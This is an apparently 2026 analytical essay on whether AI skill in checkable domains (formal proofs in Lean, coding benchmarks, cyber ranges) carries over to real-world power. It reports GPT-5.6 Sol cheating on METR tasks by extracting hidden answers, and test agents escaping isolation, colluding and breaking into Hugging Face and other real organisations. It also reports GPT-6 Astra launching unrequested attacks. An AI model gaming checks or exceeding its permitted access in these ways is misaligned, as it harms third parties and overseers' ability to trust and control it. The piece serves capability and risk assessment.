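AlphaZero's algorithm contributed directly to only two of the six projects. Other methods have since matched or beaten some of AlphaTensor's results, but AlphaTensor came first and prompted much of the later work. Without AlphaTensor, mathematicians might have taken years longer to look for a 47-step method.

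Hassabis's conditions for choosing a problem fit most of the list reasonably well. But he presents successes in his lectures, and without a list of failed projects, nobody can tell how well the conditions predict success. Researchers also didn't need to master Go to see that a clear objective and plenty of data are useful. CASP, for example, had been testing predictions of protein structures since 1994.

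Games probably contributed most by attracting people and money. Hassabis recalls that in 2010 investors had almost no interest in general AI. DeepMind's Atari program gave it something impressive to show, and Google bought the company in early 2014. Google's money later let the AlphaFold team abandon its first design and start again, which a university laboratory would have struggled to afford.

But a company could have raised money in other ways, and Google Brain did important work without a similar games programme. So the games were not technically necessary for most of these results. They probably did help DeepMind become a company that could attempt protein folding when it did, though there is no way to test this.

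## Would superhuman formal mathematics change anything outside mathematics?

AlphaTensor could practise on matrix multiplication because a computer can check a proposed method exactly. A proof assistant offers the same kind of check for almost any mathematical claim. It is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, in which every definition and step has one precise meaning. Much of the AI work on proofs uses a proof assistant called Lean. Here is a complete Lean theorem:

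```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any claims p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is also true. The second line proves it by making a pair from the second half of h, which proves q, followed by the first half, which proves p. Lean determines what each half proves and confirms that the pair matches the first line. If the halves were in their original order, the pair would prove "p and q" instead, and Lean would reject it.

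Long proofs break down into steps of this kind. An AI system can use any method to find a proof, because Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the finished proof. Lean therefore meets four of Wei's five conditions almost perfectly: its checks are objective, usually fast, easy to run in bulk and nearly free of error. It doesn't meet the fifth, a continuous reward, because a proof either passes or fails.

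Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem as "no whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2" but forgets to exclude zero. Setting all three numbers to 0 disproves the statement, and Lean would accept the disproof.

### How AlphaProof learns from Lean

AlphaProof, DeepMind's proof-writing program, treats proving as a single-player game. A position is a list of statements still to prove, and a move is one proof step. After each move, the proof assistant Lean works out what is left to prove, so it acts as both simulator and verifier. A network suggests steps and estimates how much work remains, while a tree search similar to AlphaZero's explores the suggestions. Whenever Lean accepts a complete proof, AlphaProof learns from it.

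A prover needs many different statements to practise on, whereas a chess program can practise from one starting position. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind trained AlphaProof by using a language model to translate about a million problems, from school exercises to competition questions, into Lean. The resulting training set had about 80 million statements. Mistranslations do little harm, since AlphaProof can learn just as well by proving or disproving a statement that differs from the original problem.

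AlphaProof tackles a hard problem by generating many variants of it and training on those before trying again. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, though people first translated the problems into Lean and some solutions took up to three days. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two Lean systems have since each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a very difficult contest for American undergraduates.

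### Where does AI mathematics stand?

Competition problems have known solutions, and so do those in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. An automatic check compares the system's final answer with the correct one and ignores the reasoning. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had solved before.

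Open problems are a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Systems must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate checker confirms that it settles exactly the given statement.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems on a budget of $300 each, while four other models solved none. With larger budgets, Astra raised its total to five. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, which is expensive for a computer program but much less than years of a mathematician's time would cost. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* listed 17 of the problems as solved, many of them through a single release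 from OpenAI.

That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)) and revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

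The table shows where the best-known results stood in late November 2026. The last three answer famous questions about fluids, computation and particle physics, which come up below.

| OpenAI's result | Lean proof? | Independent review | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | For about 42% of main results | Partial | Three withdrawn, 14 revised |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 September | Yes | A team led from Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the paper | The two don't match, though the Lean proof may well be right |
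| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October | Yes, for a slightly weaker result | Under way | Anthropic published its own proof, and two computer scientists wrote simpler ones |
| Yang–Mills theory exists, 26 October | Yes | A group of physicists assessed it | Critics dispute what it establishes |

The Navier–Stokes mismatch shows that a Lean certificate doesn't automatically cover the paper published with it. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). In that case, readers who want to learn from the verified argument have to study the Lean code, which can be very long. One OpenAI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the English version could cite.

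### Can a proof make software safe?

Proof is useful in software because it can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the cases someone tried. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a proof that its code always behaved as its specification required.

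The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and took a little over two person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, and was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of code. While working on the proof, the team found 144 faults in the C code. At the same effort per line, a proof for the about 30 million lines of Linux would take nearly 70,000 person-years, even if large programs were no harder per line than small ones.

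An AI that could write such proofs cheaply would remove most of this cost, but someone would still need to write the specification. A specification for a microkernel can define precisely which program may read which part of memory. One for a web browser, a hospital's records system or a self-driving car is much harder to write. If engineers had written down the two rules behind Waymo's school bus violations, a prover could have found the conflict, but people would still have had to decide which rule should take priority.

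A software proof also relies on a model of the machine. Klein's team originally assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, was correct, and that the processor behaved as its manual described. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let a program infer secret data from side effects of how processors speed up their work. The original proof didn't cover such leaks because its model of the processor left out those side effects.

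The proof still rules out whole classes of commonly exploited mistakes, so attackers have to look for weaknesses in the hardware, the specification or the people using the system.

### What would a proof about P and NP give a codebreaker?

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Finding a cipher key belongs with the NP problems, because anyone with a sample message can test a guess. Whether P equals NP is a major open question in mathematics, and most experts think it does not.

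A proof that P and NP differ would do little for the security of encryption. It would mean that no algorithm solves the hardest NP problems quickly in every case, whereas a cipher is secure only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find. RSA, which protects much internet traffic, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and factoring could be easy even if P and NP differ.

A proof that P equals NP would mean that attackers could in principle break nearly every practical cipher in polynomial time, but polynomial time can still be far too long. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps on an n-bit input would take 10³⁰ steps on a 1,000-bit input. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 32,000 years to finish.

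The proof might not reveal a new algorithm either. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs more time and checks whatever they produce. If P equals NP, this search already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time. But if the shortest fast program is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, the search takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as that program. A proof that P equals NP without a new algorithm would therefore leave attackers with Levin's search, which they already have and which is too slow to use.

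To read other people's encrypted messages, an attacker needs a method that breaks a particular system at the key lengths people use. Finding one is a different research problem from settling whether P equals NP, and the method might not come with a proof. If someone claims to have factored an RSA number, anyone can check by multiplying the factors.

Defenders have a similar difficulty. Cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could break their system could also solve some problem believed to be hard. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard enough, and such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. The one-time pad cipher has a complete proof of secrecy, but its users must share a random key as long as all their messages combined, and anyone who steals the key can read everything.

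### A faster algorithm that nobody can run

OpenAI's result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows how far a theorem about algorithms can be from a usable program. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches on or off to satisfy a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. Programmers can translate any NP problem into 3-SAT, including the search for a cipher key. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. ETH holds that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

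On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that breaks this limit. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false, although he hadn't verified the proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review.

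*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses a small example to explain one of OpenAI's methods, which counts a puzzle's solutions by gradually changing the puzzle. The rules "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3" have five solutions. As a number T goes from 0 to 1, switch 3 gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule requires only switch 3, so the two rules no longer share a switch. The algorithm can then count three solutions for the first rule and one for the second, and multiply them to get 3. From there, it can use the line's slope of −2 to get back to 5 at T = 0. Large puzzles need curves instead of straight lines, and they don't split into separate parts as cleanly.

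OpenAI's main bound on the running time is, apart from less important factors,

2 to the power C · n · ln ln n / √(ln n)

where C is a constant that the paper doesn't give. For a million switches, √(ln n) is about 3.7 and ln ln n is about 2.6, so the exponent is n divided by 1.4 and multiplied by C. If C is 3, the exponent is 2.1n, which is worse than trying every setting. Dias and Lima calculate that with C = 3 the bound starts to help only above about 10¹²⁶ switches. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

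They also worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for puzzles with only a few rules per switch, and found that the guarantee becomes useful only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. An algorithm can sometimes run faster than its guarantee, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) notes that one of OpenAI's two algorithms is exhaustive search below about 2 to the power 10¹⁰ switches.

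Majdoddin, who used Claude models to develop and write the work, lowered the puzzle size at which Anthropic's algorithm beats existing methods. For puzzles with one rule per switch, it fell from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules to 2⁴²⁰, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also argues in his preprint that no algorithm of the same general kind can beat existing methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical version would need a new idea.

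A codebreaker would need an even larger improvement, because someone attacking a 128-bit key can already try all 2¹²⁸ keys, however many switches the 3-SAT version has. If it had 10,000 switches, a new algorithm would have to cut the exponent almost eightyfold, from 10,000 to 128, just to match trying every key.

Even within computer science, the damage may be limited. Hundreds of papers had used ETH to argue that other problems have no fast algorithm. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these arguments survive with slightly weaker conclusions if researchers adopt an older hypothesis, which the new algorithms don't contradict. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody outside his field would see immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Ryan Williams, another of the reviewers, was more hopeful and said the result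 might lead to much more efficient computing in many settings.

### Theorems about fluids and particles

In physics and engineering, a theorem is useful only as far as its assumptions fit the world. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the Millennium Prize problem about them is to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth. Engineers already use approximate solutions to design wings, then test the wings in wind tunnels. The equations treat air as a continuous substance, although it is made of molecules, so a solution that predicted infinite speed at some point would show where they stop describing real air. To design better wings, engineers need faster and more accurate ways to calculate turbulence, which a proof that settles the prize problem need not provide.

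Yang–Mills theory underlies modern particle physics. Its predictions already match experiments, so many physicists took its mathematical existence for granted before OpenAI announced a proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence, and that the official prize rules also require proof of further properties of the theory.

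OpenAI also claimed to have constructed a "completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. If he is right, the theorem can be correct and still not describe our universe. Lean can't detect this kind of error, because only experiments can show which equations describe nature.

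Quantum computing provides a less disputed case. In November an AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the result rules out certain quantum speed-ups that most researchers never expected to exist. He calls the conjecture a big open problem but says the proof won't change how anyone builds a quantum computer.

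### When mathematical skill would matter more

Proving famous conjectures is a small and probably the least useful part of what a superhuman mathematician could do. It could also look directly for practical methods. Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found cryptographic weaknesses, after spending $100,000 on computing. Cryptographers can often test an attack by running it, so turning a theorem into a practical result can take little further work. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of the ten results that OpenAI published days later bears on lattice cryptography. The main new standards for resisting quantum computers rely on lattice problems, so a practical attack on them would matter a great deal.

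If proofs were easy to produce, they could also do more for software than the seL4 example suggests. Much of the software that most needs protection has a fairly clear purpose. Chrome already uses cryptographic arithmetic code from Fiat Cryptography, an MIT project that generates such code with machine-checked proofs. An AI could extend this to file systems, network software and compilers, and many programs could share one carefully reviewed specification. Removing the common weaknesses would help defenders a lot, even though others would remain.

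Theorems with no practical use sometimes lead to useful ones. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that linear programming, a standard way of planning production and transport, has a polynomial-time algorithm, but his method was too slow in practice. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found another that worked well, and industry adopted algorithms derived from it. RSA encryption relies on number theory that Leonhard Euler developed in the eighteenth century, long before computers existed. AI might shorten such delays, especially since mathematicians are adopting it quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

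These examples are good evidence that mathematics will eventually matter outside mathematics, but weaker evidence that whoever has the best prover will gain power, because Euler's theorem and Khachiyan's and Karmarkar's papers were available to everyone. But whoever had a practical attack on a common cipher could benefit from keeping it secret. Published results are therefore a poor guide to the largest risk. Although companies gain prestige by announcing that they have solved a famous problem, a government that could read its rivals' messages would have strong reasons to hide it.

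## Do software and hacking combine checkable training with real-world effects?

A program can have effects as soon as someone runs it, while a theorem about fluids has no practical effect until an engineer finds a use for it. Banks, hospitals and power stations depend on software, and a computer can check much of a programmer's work automatically. Programming and hacking are therefore the strongest challenge so far to the claim that mastering a learnable domain gives an AI little power outside it.

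### Why code suits reinforcement learning

Developers can turn the history of almost any well-tested software project into practice problems. They restore the project's files to how they were just before a programmer fixed a bug, describe the bug to the model and let it edit the files. Then they run the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software works correctly, and reward the model if every test passes. The tests often finish in seconds, and restoring the files takes even less time. Thousands of copies of a model can practise at once without breaking anything. Programming therefore meets all three of Karpathy's conditions.

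Go is as easy to practise as coding, but a Go move only changes the board. A coding model practises on real programs, written in the same languages used for payment systems and hospital records. The racing drone Swift had to cope with real air that behaved differently from the air in its simulator, but a line of Python does the same thing in a training exercise as in a hospital, as long as the two machines have the same setup.

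Passing tests is weaker evidence of success than winning at Go, because the rules of Go define winning, while tests check only a sample of what a program does. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and its tests check that 2 and 5 give 5 and that 3 and 3 give 3. A function that always returns the second number passes both. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers would take about 585 years at a billion pairs per second. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that passes them but doesn't work correctly.

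### Scores on SWE-bench

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, from 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. To solve the problem, its change must make certain failing tests pass without breaking any others. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

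In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed, so it examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84% unless it guessed well or had seen the answers.

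Models had often seen the answers. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to an option the project's programmers had added in a later release.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If only 70% are sound, at least ten points of the top score must come from broken tasks, such as those with tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. But even if models went from failing all the broken tasks to passing all of them, that would explain only about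 30 of the 57 points of improvement.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a scale that doesn't have a maximum of 100%. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then tests AI models on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, it fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The curve has the form

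p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon measures a task's difficulty and not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people.

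METR's January 2026 version of the measure had 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. Using this version, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, almost a sevenfold increase per year. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast looked much too cautious within two months.

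By then the estimates had become very uncertain, because the newest models could do nearly all the tasks. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out attempts with cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
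| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first two rows come from Cotra. The others come from an evaluation by METR (2026), which caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR considers none of the three figures reliable, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours with these tasks as unreliable.

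Measuring tasks in hours can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller step than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The human times are also rough. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The people METR timed were new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for a regular member of the team.

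Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

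Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly exceed what AI can do in real work. His main evidence is OpenAI's record of its research staff's assignments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help finished 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was only 25% for software that runs finished models for users. These assignments differ from METR's tasks in many ways, so the gap between benchmarks and real work is hard to measure exactly, but it is large. However, the 46% rate was up from 23% in March, so performance on messy work is also improving quickly.

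### From passing tests to finished software

A code change that passes its tests still has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by AI, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed human changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, without being told which were which. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR adjusted the AI results to account for their strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

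Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the fault. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work in response to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower today. The study is much better evidence about what test scores mean than about what AI can do with feedback.

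*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed programmers who did get feedback. It analysed 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes they completed within a year. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Comparing developers with colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months gives a smaller increase of 46%, the paper's main estimate. Two other methods gave smaller and less certain estimates of the effect of switching to AI.

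The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same. But colleagues couldn't keep up with reviews. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. After developers adopted AI, their output rose by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

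Most of the gain from AI coding tools disappears before it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Using every type of AI coding tool raised the number of saved changes by 180%, but projects worked on by only 50% and released versions by 30%. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces it examined, but total use of new apps did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations.

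Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, AI output and human effort are strong complements, which means that having more of one is of little use without more of the other. The estimated strength of this effect corresponds to a formula like

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code that AI helps to produce and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The equal weights are only for illustration. Doubling X while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying X by ten raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would not raise it any further. The limit would move only if AI took over the human stages too, as automated review had begun to do at the company He and colleagues studied.

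### How a computer can score a break-in

Hacking exercises are even easier to score than programming exercises. The organisers hide a secret in a computer system, and an attacker who produces it succeeds. They can run the system as virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and restore it from a saved copy after each attempt. A route the organisers never intended usually counts as a real success, because attackers look for unintended routes. But a model that passes programming tests in an unintended way has probably failed to write useful software.

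An attacker also avoids most of the human steps that limit software developers. Nobody has to review the attack, approve its release or choose to install it. The attacker still has to profit from the access without getting caught, for example by selling stolen data or demanding a ransom.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures these skills on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over a small company's network. With a 95% chance of success at each step and no retries, the attacker would complete all 32 steps 19% of the time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range in April 2026, and that the simulated network is weakly defended.

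AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. To solve it, a model had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password for a fictional company's research network. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models had succeeded by 1 December.

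| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts and adds that an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. The models received no guidance beyond the objective. They worked out possible weaknesses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

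### How the range differs from a defended network

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. A setup mistake gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach first, although they still had no passwords. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Most importantly, the range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders.

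Zero Energy also lacked things that often help attackers, such as employees who click on fraudulent emails and old machines that nobody has updated. It had no cloud services, which most companies rely on, so it is unclear how well the result applies to real networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But the NCSC also cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team.

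The missing security team could matter a lot in a 15-hour attack. If a team had a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, a 15-hour attack would stay hidden about 21% of the time, and a five-hour attack about 59% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours. Faster models therefore give defenders less chance to respond, even if the models get no better at hiding.

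### When test agents reached real organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

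Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests with faulty settings, Anadolu Agency reported. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also cites incidents in AISI's testing and at Meta. In all cases the developers had asked the systems only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

These incidents are strong evidence that hacking skill carries over from exercises to real systems. They also show that little may separate the two, because the boundary around a hacking exercise consists mainly of network settings and other software, which are what the system has learned to get past. A chess program, by contrast, can't make a move outside chess, however carelessly engineers set up its computer.

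METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked. Their behaviour resembles GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on coding tasks, except that they broke into another company's computers to seek a better score. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI can gain lasting money or control by hacking, because the agents were apparently not trying to do so.

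AISI has since tested for the same behaviour in an environment simulated entirely by a language model, so that no action could affect a real computer. With its safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reports that it completed one type of unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may behave differently in a simulation than on a real network, but the real incidents suggest that the result is not just an artefact of the simulation.

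### Can defenders use the same skills?

Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws, and they have some advantages over attackers. They have their own source code, can search it before releasing a program, and can fix a flaw once for all customers. AI developers can also give trusted defenders a model's full abilities while keeping safeguards on the public version.

Attackers, however, may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 20 flaws that would each let an intruder in, and its makers have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. There is still a 64% chance that at least one remains. Raising the chance of fixing each flaw to 99% lowers this to 18%. Searching for flaws therefore helps a lot only if it is very thorough, so organisations also need ways to detect and contain an intruder.

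Fixing a security flaw also takes longer than finding one. People usually have to review, release and install the fix, and Demirer and colleagues found that most of AI's gains disappear at these stages. Maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes that had passed every test, and a faulty repair to a hospital's records system could do as much harm as an attack. In a study by He and colleagues, the gains were smallest in old code, yet old systems often need repairs most.

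The NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, watch their systems continuously, and disconnect old equipment that they can't update or monitor. It admits that little of this advice is new. A hospital can't easily disconnect an old scanner that its doctors use every day.

In the long run, defenders may still benefit more. A program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, and each repair permanently removes one. Proofs like seL4's could rule out whole classes of flaws. But real software changes, and the number of changes per developer roughly doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, so programmers may add new flaws as fast as others remove old ones. The greatest danger will probably come soon after a more capable model appears, when attackers may be able to use it against systems that nobody has had time to repair.

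## Can AI research be automated by training on what can be measured?

Much of AI research is programming, so a system that programs well can help build its successor. If the successor is better at AI research, it can help build the next one faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. How far training on automatic scores can take this process depends on how much of AI research a computer can score.

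Some AI research takes only minutes to score. An agent can change the code that trains a small language model, run it, and see whether training got faster or the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) fell. In March 2026, Karpathy released a program that repeats this cycle automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of tests with automatic scores and notes that agents have beaten experts on several such tasks.

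A small training run serves as a simulator for a large one, and like other simulators it can mislead. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. An idea that would help a large model can therefore show little benefit in a small one, and full-size trials are expensive.

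Other parts of research can't be scored quickly, such as choosing a question, deciding what evidence would settle it and noticing when an approach has failed. Experts often disagree about whether the resulting work is good. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A reward based on such judgements would be very noisy.

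### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that found a 48-step method for multiplying 4×4 matrices, works on problems that have an automatic score. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. The system then repeats a cycle that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes:

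1. It takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the new programs and runs the evaluator on them.
4. It adds the highest-scoring correct programs to the database.

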